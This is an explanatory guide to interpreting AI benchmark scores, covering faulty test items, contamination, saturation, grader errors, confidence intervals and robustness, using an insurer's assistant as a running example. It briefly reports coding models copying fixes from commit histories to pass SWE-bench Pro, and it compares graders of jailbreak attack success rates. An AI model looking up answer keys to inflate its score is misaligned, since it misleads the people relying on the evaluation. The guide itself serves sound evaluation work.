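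Shared conditions can also keep attempts from being independent. If the tester makes all three attempts while the claims system is down, all three fail. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists a common prompt template and the state of a cache (a store of earlier results) as other examples, and proves that variation in such conditions can only push pass^k above pᵏ. It treats a large gap between the two as a warning that the runs weren't independent. Three runs within one hour can therefore make the insurer's assistant look more consistent than it would be for a member who files three claims over a year.

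In practice, a tester runs each task n times and counts c successes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* estimates pass^k as (c/n)ᵏ, which is too high on average. *WRIT* (2026), which tests customer-facing agents, instead uses the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With three successes in four runs, there are four possible groups of three, and only one leaves out the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%, compared with 42% from the simpler formula. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the matching estimator for pass@k, the share of groups that contain at least one success. In this example it is 100%, because with only one failure, every group of three includes a success.

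The choice of measure matters on real benchmarks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two tests of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and one in Epoch's own harness. The model solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each test. Across the two tests, it solved eight problems at least once (17%), so it solved only four both times (8%).

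### Faulty test items

A test item is faulty if a correct answer can fail or an incorrect one can pass. The best-documented cases come from coding. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of each bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The benchmark was already a cleaned-up version of an earlier one, with its 500 problems selected after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699.

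OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details missing from the description. For one of these problems, a working repair failed unless it contained a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. For one of these, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three even though the description mentioned only one.

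The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had struggled on them. Flaws are likely to be more common in those problems than in the 362 it did not audit. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, so if all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and it had risen only six points in six months.

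OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that one as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review of these by AI agents, supervised by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The tasks that the filter passed did not get such a detailed review, so the true number could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the full set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This range is lower partly because OpenAI's count also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

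Those easy passes matter to a buyer because they inflate the score. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete repair could pass. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If only 66–73% of the tasks are sound, at least 8 to 14 points of that score come from broken ones. Some of those passes may be good repairs that also satisfied odd tests, but the total score doesn't show how many.

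Even mathematics benchmarks can contain many errors, though each problem has one right answer. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, and at its release Epoch AI estimated that 7% of them contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. By the time the corrected version came out on 12 June, Epoch had repaired 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. An early estimate of a benchmark's error rate may therefore be far too low, even when the publisher is careful and looks for mistakes.

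According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models rank in a similar order on the corrected version of the benchmark, but all of them score higher. The old scores were therefore probably good enough for choosing the better of two models, but they underestimated how many such problems a model can solve. The insurer's claim of "at least 90%" is also about how many problems a model can solve, so faulty items can distort it.

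The insurer can run a low-cost version of these audits on its own 500 questions. Two claims handlers could independently answer each question from the policy documents, and a third could review every disagreement. They should also reread the questions that several good models got wrong, because those are more likely to be faulty. Finally, they should reread a sample of the questions that every model got right to look for any that are too easy, which OpenAI's first audit could not have found.

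### Contamination

A model may succeed on test items because they were in its training data. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who have never seen them. This can easily happen by accident, because developers train models on large amounts of public text and code, and SWE-bench's problems, repairs and release notes are all public.

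OpenAI searched for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the official repair and up to 15 turns to elicit details, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. Each of the three models could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI used a further judge to check whether GPT-5 had leaked the answer.

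This kind of probe can prove that a model has seen a particular item, but a model that fails to recite an item may still have learned from it. OpenAI doesn't give the share of contaminated problems or the number of points they added to any score. Another sign of contamination is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Faulty items therefore make contamination distort scores more, because a hidden requirement favours models that have seen the solution.

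A tester with both exposed and unexposed items can compare a model's accuracy on the two groups. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, while Epoch holds back the rest or their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problem set | Accuracy where OpenAI has the solutions | Accuracy on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
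| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% | 55% |

The difference in the first row is consistent with contamination, but the difference in the second row is in the opposite direction, and neither is statistically significant. The comparison provides no evidence that OpenAI's access raised the score, but it can't rule out a modest effect because only 20 problems in Tier 4 were held out.

A model can also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past code changes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, cites a finding by the coding company Cursor that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs on this benchmark came from looking up the fix. When Cursor blocked the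 history and restricted web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This account is second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model. If the figures are right, the model could solve most of the looked-up tasks without help, because those tasks would make up about 55 points of its original score and it lost only about 14 under the restrictions.

Whether looking something up counts as cheating depends on the claim the score is used to support. FrontierMath's rules allow models to search for mathematical papers, and the insurer's assistant is supposed to consult policy documents. Looking things up would be a problem only if the model found the answer key, because it won't have one when members ask new questions.

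Keeping test problems private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them, but the problems can still have other faults. Nearly all of FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, yet 42% had errors, perhaps partly because few outsiders could inspect them. Private problems also aren't necessarily new. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

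New items have a similar advantage, but only temporarily. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), gives the example of LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources. A question that was new for last year's models may be in the training data of this year's. The publisher must therefore keep replacing items, which makes scores from different editions hard to compare.

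The insurer can write private questions about its own policies, but it should avoid copying them from its public help pages, which models may have memorised. To check for memorisation, it can change a figure in the policy text, such as a deductible from $500 to $650, and ask the question again. A model that still answers $500 is relying on memory or has misread the text, and would mislead members when the policy changes. Running the test also means sending the questions to each provider, so the insurer should make sure each contract forbids training on them.

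### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models from each other. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks. According to Ulurmak and Kurban's summary, 29 of them showed high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and still 42.9% among those less than two years old, so the insurer can't assume that a recent benchmark can still distinguish between its candidates.

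Ulurmak and Kurban stress that saturation depends on how closely the top models cluster relative to the uncertainty in their scores, not on reaching a particular score. A benchmark with many faulty items can therefore saturate well below 100%. Saturation also depends on the configuration. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness, all six of Astra's effort levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, with high effort ahead of max, so the scores barely distinguished the settings. With the Standard harness, the same six settings ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

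Faulty questions matter most near the top of the scale. Suppose 25 of the insurer's 500 questions have a wrong answer in the key. A model that answers every question correctly then scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have given the key's wrong answer to at least ten questions, perhaps because both its answers and the key were based on the same outdated policy, so a higher score is a bad sign above 95%. The faulty questions matter much less lower down the scale. Models that score 60% and 75% differ by 75 questions, so 25 faulty ones could not reverse their order.

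Errors in the answer key can also make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures. If a 500-question benchmark has 25 such errors, a model with 60% accuracy fails 200 questions, and at most 25 of those failures come from the key. A model with 92% accuracy fails 40, and more than half of those could come from the key. A buyer who sees a strong model fail should therefore check the answer key on the failed questions before blaming the model.

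Small benchmarks reach this point sooner. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it, which corresponds to 36 problems. A rival that solved one more would lead by 2.4 points, and a single faulty problem could create or erase that lead. (Even with perfect items, chance adds its own uncertainty, which has to be calculated separately.)

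A buyer can't use a saturated benchmark to rank models by accuracy, but may still be able to use it to judge whether a model is accurate enough. If the insurer needs 90% accuracy and three candidates score 96%, 97% and 97% on representative and carefully checked questions, all three probably meet the requirement. The insurer can choose between them by price, speed or consistency over repeated attempts. If it wants to rank them by accuracy, it needs harder questions, and it should report those results separately.

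### What a sound score supports for the insurer

Suppose that one candidate model passes all five checks. The insurer ran it at the effort level it can afford, with the relevant policy page in the input, on 500 private questions that two claims handlers had verified. It ran each question three times:

| Result over three attempts | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right all three times | 430 | 1,290 |
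| Right twice | 25 | 50 |
| Right once | 10 | 10 |
| Never right | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 1,350 of 1,500 |

Pass@1 is 90%, pass^3 is 86% and pass@3 is 93%. The insurer can therefore expect the model, given the right page and these settings, to answer about 90% of questions like these correctly at the first attempt, subject to sampling error and any grading mistakes. The insurer can also compare this model with another that it tested in the same way.

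The table is more useful than the 90% alone. Of the 150 wrong answers, 105 come from the 35 questions the model never got right, so asking it again would not help with those. If most of these questions concern one subject, such as cover for treatment abroad, the insurer could send questions on that subject to its staff and remove up to 70% of the errors in the test. The other 45 wrong answers come from questions the model sometimes answers correctly, so asking twice and checking whether the answers disagree might catch some of them.

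The score does not cover claim filings, or questions for which the assistant must find the right page itself.

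## Checking the grader and the margin of error

The insurer's 90% comes from 1,500 answers to 500 questions. The grader may have marked some of those answers wrongly, and a different 500 questions would have given a somewhat different figure. Using more questions reduces the error that comes from the choice of questions, but it doesn't correct a grader that passes too many bad answers, because the grader will keep doing so however long the test is.

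### What each kind of grader mistakes for success

An exact-match grader compares the response with an answer key. It often rejects correct answers because of their format, as it did with "96.12" on CORE-Bench. It also accepts lucky guesses, so random guessing would score about 25% on insurance questions with four options.

Unit tests run the model's code and check what it does. They can pass an incomplete repair, as on SWE-bench Pro, or code that works but is too badly written to keep.

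A keyword rule searches the response for listed phrases. In jailbreak tests, these are often refusals such as "I cannot help", and the rule counts every response without one as a successful attack. It therefore wrongly counts gibberish, off-topic replies and unusually worded refusals as harmful help.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from human-labelled examples how to score responses. It can misjudge responses unlike those examples. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a classifier that marked responses containing only an end-of-text marker as harmful, until its developers filtered such responses out.

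A language-model judge reads the response and marks it according to written instructions. It can cope with varied wording, but the way a response is presented may affect its score. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had three small models rate answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, while aiming to keep the information the same, lowered the average ratings by 0.44 to 1.95 points. Padding raised two models' ratings by about 0.2 and lowered the third's by 0.28. All three did rate answers with deliberate reasoning errors lower, by 1.12 to 4.53 points.

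People can usually tell a useful answer from a merely well-presented one. But they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with each other.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which researches AI capabilities, had four maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 of the benchmark's 500 bugs. METR asked them whether they would accept each patch into the project, but did not tell them who or what had written it.

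Even after METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the unit tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were for patches that didn't fix the bug or that broke other code. The tests rarely failed a valid patch. Maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 of the bugs, and this had happened for only one bug.

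To measure the maintainers' inconsistency, METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

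METR does not conclude that the models can't produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer as a human programmer would, and better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may be different today. The right grader also depends on the claim being made about the model. If the insurer wants to add a model's patches to its claims software without further work, the maintainers' verdict is more relevant.

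### How grader errors change a measured rate

Suppose the insurer wants to know how often its assistant gives wrong answers, and a grader flags the answers it judges to be wrong. The grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it flags.

Out of N answers, N × true rate are wrong, and the grader flags a share of them equal to the TPR. The other N × (1 − true rate) are acceptable, and it flags a share of those equal to the FPR. Adding the two groups of flagged answers and dividing by N gives:

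measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, and the grader flags 90% of wrong answers (a TPR of 0.90) and 5% of acceptable ones (an FPR of 0.05). Among 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong and the grader flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 acceptable answers. The measured failure rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are acceptable. False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because the grader then has more acceptable answers to flag by mistake.

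If the insurer knows the TPR and FPR, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Here that is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%.

The correction is very sensitive to the FPR when failures are rare. The same 6.7% would imply a true rate of 3.1% if the FPR were 4%, but only 0.8% if it were 6%. Checking the grader on 200 acceptable answers would leave the FPR uncertain by about three points either way, which is far too much for this correction. Narrowing that to one point would take about 1,800 acceptable answers.

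A cheaper option would be to have a claims handler read the 67 flagged answers, which would remove the 49 false alarms and leave 18 real failures, or 1.8%. The two failures the grader missed would still be uncounted, but they change the result much less than the false alarms did.

### Why equal accuracy does not make a comparison fair

A buyer might hope that grader errors cancel out when the same grader marks two models. Chouldechova and colleagues show that they may not, even if the grader is equally accurate on both. In their example, attacks on two systems succeed exactly 50% of the time, and the grader marks 80% of the responses from each system correctly. Yet it measures an attack success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply the following marks for every 100 attacks:

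| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks marked as successful | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failed attacks marked as successful | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Marking errors | 20 | 20 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The grader makes 20 errors on each system. It mostly misses successful attacks on system A and mostly raises false alarms on system B, so A looks safer than B even though they are equally safe.

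This example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A model used as a judge can also score its own responses higher. The insurer should therefore measure the TPR and FPR separately for each of its five candidates, and avoid using any of them as the judge.

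### One set of attacks, three graders

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader can change attack success rates. They tested eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, giving each model the same 50 harmful requests. All three are small open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights. The graders were a keyword rule, a trained classifier and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which followed published instructions for judging whether a response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is.

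| Attack success rate | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method with the largest disagreement, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Average of eight methods, three models | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 attempts each, Llama 2 only | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The method in the first row ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and the classifier, but last under the model judge. The researchers read the 50 final responses that this method got from Vicuna and found that 31 only restated the request. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule counts them as successes even though they give no help.

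The model judge was sometimes less strict than the classifier. Another method scored zero with the classifier on all three models but averaged 37.3% with the judge. The two graders may use different definitions of success, so their disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Someone would have to label the individual responses independently to find out.

For the last row, the researchers sent Llama 2 the original requests without any jailbreak, 100 times each. After one attempt per request, all three graders gave a success rate of 0%. After 100 attempts, the keyword rule gave 100%, which means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent. One author read the responses informally and estimated a success rate of about 42%, close to the model judge's 50%.

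Extra attempts raise the success rate partly by giving the attack more chances to work, but they also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, it will credit 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% of goals with a success after 50 attempts, even if every attempt failed. A false positive rate that seems harmless for single responses can therefore greatly inflate a score that counts a goal as reached after any one success. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two methods on Vicuna, the methods' ranking reversed, from 64% against 32% to 16% against 66%.

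The researchers acknowledge several limits. The study covers three small models and 50 requests, so its percentages may not apply to larger models or deployed products. They did not repeat the whole experiment to measure chance variation, and they claim no statistical significance. They also did not validate the model judge, which helped to construct two of the eight attacks. One of those two had the highest average success rate with that judge, 52.7%, compared with 6.7% with the classifier, so its lead may partly reflect the judge's role in constructing it. But a gap as large as 96.0% against 2.7% is hard to attribute to chance, and it is good evidence that attack success rates from different graders are not comparable.

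### Validating a model judge

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check a model judge against human judgements on a representative sample of responses. It also suggests using several judges or sets of instructions and measuring how often they agree. If a program can check the answers, a rule-based grader may be better, because a model judge can mark the same response differently at different times.

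The insurer could have two claims handlers independently mark a random sample of answers from every candidate model, without seeing the judge's marks. It should compare the marks answer by answer, because the judge and a handler can give the same total even if their marks differ on many answers. It is also useful to know how often the handlers agree with each other. If they agree on only 85% of answers, 85% agreement between the judge and either handler doesn't suggest that the judge is faulty.

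Nguyen and colleagues recommend two further checks: marking the same responses again, and changing details that should not matter, such as formatting. They also warn that validation done with one judge model may not hold for another. If the insurer's provider replaces the model behind the judge, the insurer should validate the judge again.

A small sample of human-graded answers can also correct the judge's overall pass rate. The International Network mentions prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form adjusts the judge's average by its average error on the sample. Suppose the judge passes 93% of all 500 answers. On a random sample of 100, it passes 94 while the claims handlers pass 90, so its pass rate is four points too high. The corrected accuracy is 93 − 4 = 89%. This method avoids estimating the TPR and FPR separately, but the correction has its own margin of error because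 it comes from only 100 answers.

### The margin of error on a score

Even a perfect grader can't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of questions. Give each right answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0. If the true accuracy is p, the variance of one score is p × (1 − p). The average of n independent scores has a variance n times smaller, and the square root of that is the standard error:

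standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 90% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is about four points, giving an interval from 86% to 94%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions.

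With 500 questions, the margin of error is 2.6 points. A score of exactly 90% is not enough to support the insurer's claim of "at least 90%", because the true accuracy could easily be 88%. The model would have to answer about 462 questions correctly (92.4%) for the whole interval to lie above 90%.

NIST took comments until the end of March 2026 on draft guidance for automated benchmarks. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing*, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors. Few of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported either. If a release table omits both, the insurer can estimate the margin of error from the score and the number of items.

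The insurer asked each question three times, but repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one, so it would be wrong to use n = 1,500 and report a margin of 1.5 points. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on the particular questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from performance on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy).

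For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again. The insurer's model was inconsistent on only 35 of the 500 questions, so the margin is 0.8 points. The margin for generalized accuracy is 2.4 points because it also includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. Repeating the same questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so asking each one three times instead of once narrowed the margin only from 2.6 to 2.4 points. The insurer needs the 2.4-point margin because its claim is about questions that members have yet to ask.

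NIST also fitted a statistical model (a generalized linear mixed model) to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model together. This method requires more assumptions but often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but they answered individual questions less consistently when the task was identifying logical fallacies than when it was reading tables. Repeated attempts at each question are more useful for tasks like the fallacy one, while tasks like the table one benefit more from additional questions.

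These margins hold only if nobody used the test questions to improve the result. If the insurer adjusts its system prompt until the model does well on its 500 questions, the final score will be too high. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such experiments. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final score. That would leave the insurer 100 to 150 questions for the final score and a margin of five or six points, so it may want to write more questions.

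### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A answers 450 of the 500 questions correctly and model B answers 435, a lead of three points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the margin on the difference would be 3.9 points, and the lead could be due to chance. But they answered the same questions, and those that both got right or both got wrong do not contribute to the difference. Let b be the number of questions that only A got right and c the number that only B got right:

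difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

If b is 25 and c is 10, the margin falls to 2.3 points. The interval for A's lead then runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points, so A is probably better on questions of this kind. If b is 60 and c is 45, the lead is still three points but the margin is 4.0, so the insurer can't tell which model is better.

This calculation requires the result for every question, which the two totals in a release table don't provide. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the outcome for each request, which the insurer can do in its own tests.

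### Related items

The formulas also assume that questions are independent, so that a mistake on one says nothing about the next. Suppose the insurer's 200 questions consist of 40 groups of five, and each group is about one policy clause. A model that misreads a clause may get all five of its questions wrong. A standard correction estimates how many independent questions the test is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

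Here m is the number of questions in each group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If r is 0.5, the 200 questions give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the margin on a score of 90% rises from four points to seven. Five questions about five different clauses would therefore be more useful than five versions of the same question.

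Small human samples need the same scrutiny. METR divided its results by 68%, the share of previously accepted patches that maintainers accepted again, but that share comes from only 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A model with an unadjusted acceptance rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

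### When the test finds no failures

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 264 harmful requests and it complies with none of them. The standard error formula gives zero, which would wrongly suggest that failure is impossible. Instead, the tester can ask how high the true failure rate could be without making this result very surprising. If the rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

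upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 264 requests, the limit is about 1.1%. If the insurer received 1,000 such requests a day, a test with no failures would still be compatible with about 11 failures a day. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

If the grader misses 10% of failures (a TPR of 0.90), the limit rises to about 1.25%. It is higher still if the 264 results come from 88 requests sent three times each. If the assistant always responds to a request in the same way, the tester has only 88 independent results, and the limit is about 3.3%.

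## Judging a robustness score

A margin of error shows how the insurer's score might change with other questions of the same kind, but not how it might change if people worded those questions differently. Where a test question reads "Does this policy cover arthroscopic knee surgery?", a member may type "is my knee op covered". The insurer needs a robustness score to find out how much such differences matter.

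### Four properties called robustness

Testers use the word "robustness" for four properties, and a model can have any of them without the others.

A model is stable under rewording or reformatting if it still answers correctly when a tester rephrases the question, reorders the answer options or labels them with numbers instead of letters.

A model is stable under natural changes of input if its accuracy holds up for new users, languages or types of document. This is harder to test. The insurer could translate its 500 questions into Spanish and compare the results question by question, but the translations may not resemble what Spanish-speaking members type. If it collects real Spanish questions instead, they will also differ from the English ones in subject and difficulty, so a lower score wouldn't prove that language was the cause.

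A model is stable across repeated runs if it gets the same result from exactly the same input. The insurer's model was stable on 465 of its 500 questions.

Resistance to a deliberate adversary needs its own tests, because stability under ordinary rewording is little evidence of it.

### Four measures from one set of answers

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, then asks five rewordings of each. The model correctly answers 90 of the originals and 410 of the 500 rewordings. It gets 60 questions right in all six versions.

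| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under alteration | Correct answers to altered items ÷ all answers to altered items | 410 ÷ 500 = 82% |
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy as written − average accuracy under alteration | 90 − 82 = 8 points |
| Worst-case accuracy | Items right in every version ÷ all items | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| Conditional failure rate | Solved items that fail in at least one altered version ÷ items solved as written | 30 ÷ 90 = 33% |

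The 8-point drop and the 33% conditional failure rate are both correct, so a developer could report the first and a critic the second. If members' wording resembles the rewordings, the drop means about 80,000 more errors per million requests. The conditional failure rate matters more if the insurer is worried about two members with the same policy getting different answers. The 33% is based on only 90 solved questions, so its margin of error is almost ten points.

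Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, give a published set of formulas. Their benchmark tests how well models analyse spreadsheets and other data files when the tester rearranges the files without changing the answer. Their conditional rate counts altered versions, where the 33% counts items:

ASR = altered versions answered wrongly ÷ all altered versions (both only for items solved as written)

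ASR usually stands for "attack success rate", but no attacker is involved here. The "attack" may be only a change in column order, so a buyer should not compare this figure with a jailbreak result.

In the example, the 90 solved questions have 450 rewordings. The model got 90 rewordings wrong in total, but some of those belong to the ten questions it failed in their original wording. If it failed all 50 rewordings of those ten, it failed 40 of the 450, and the ASR is 8.9%. If it got 20 of the 50 right, it failed the other 30 and 60 of the 450, and the ASR is 13.3%.

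Shi and colleagues also report a robustness accuracy drop (RAD). For each item the model solved as written, they take the share of altered versions it failed. They add up these shares and divide by the number of all items. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on the items as written minus the RAD. With 40 failures the RAD is 8 points, the same as the ordinary drop. With 60 failures it is 12 points, because the RAD excludes the 20 questions that the model failed as written but solved when reworded. In the ordinary drop, those 20 offset a third of the losses.

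Every conditional rate also includes some run-to-run variation. In the insurer's earlier test, the model got about 450 of 500 questions right on any one attempt, but it got about 20 of those 450 (4.4%) wrong at least once in the other two attempts, with the same wording. The tester should therefore resend the original questions as many times as there are rewordings, use the failure rate on those repeats as a baseline, and attribute only the failures above it to the rewording.

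### What accuracy can conceal

The best reason to compute these scores is that a model can answer correctly using features of the question unrelated to its content. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, looked for this in medical benchmarks that pair multiple-choice questions with images such as X-rays. They selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image.

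GPT-5 answered 66.3% of questions correctly with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing would give 20%. Without the image, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score to 32.0%, OpenAI's o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 33.1%. Shuffling doesn't change the right answer, so some of the models' success without images seems to have depended on the order of the options. With the image, shuffling did not lower scores, and GPT-5's rose to 70.9%.

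GPT-5's drop of 5.7 points is only ten questions, so chance may explain part of it. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because every model's score fell. A buyer could not have predicted the drop from the original accuracy of 66.3%. The insurer can run a similar check by removing the photograph from questions that come with a photographed letter and counting how often the model still answers confidently.

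### Rewording and reformatting

Early studies found that changing a prompt's format or wording can have large effects. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of the prompt and saw the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B vary by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5 the median spread was 6.4 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, in which rewording the prompts also changed the models' ranking.

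Part of this instability came from the graders. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. A common way to grade multiple-choice questions is to take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, ignoring its written response. Graded this way, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model graded the written responses, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open-weight models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means the same order every time). A careful rule-based grader for mathematics, which recognises equivalent expressions, was about as steady as the model grader.

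Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of grading, but their own human check supports only the narrower conclusion that average accuracy is stable across versions of the instructions. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked with 12 versions of the instructions. For 27% of the questions, at least one version changed the verdict. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

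*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found the same split. Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 38.3% to 37.4%, but on 30% of the questions its mark (correct, incorrect or not attempted) varied with the wording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, and its marks varied on 15% of the questions. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither group was fully stable. Most of the 13 models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for a model the insurer would buy today.

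One wording per question may be enough for the insurer to rank candidates, since *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that rewording largely preserved the order of models. But the insurer needs the results for each question if it wants to promise members consistent answers.

### Repeated runs and changed tools

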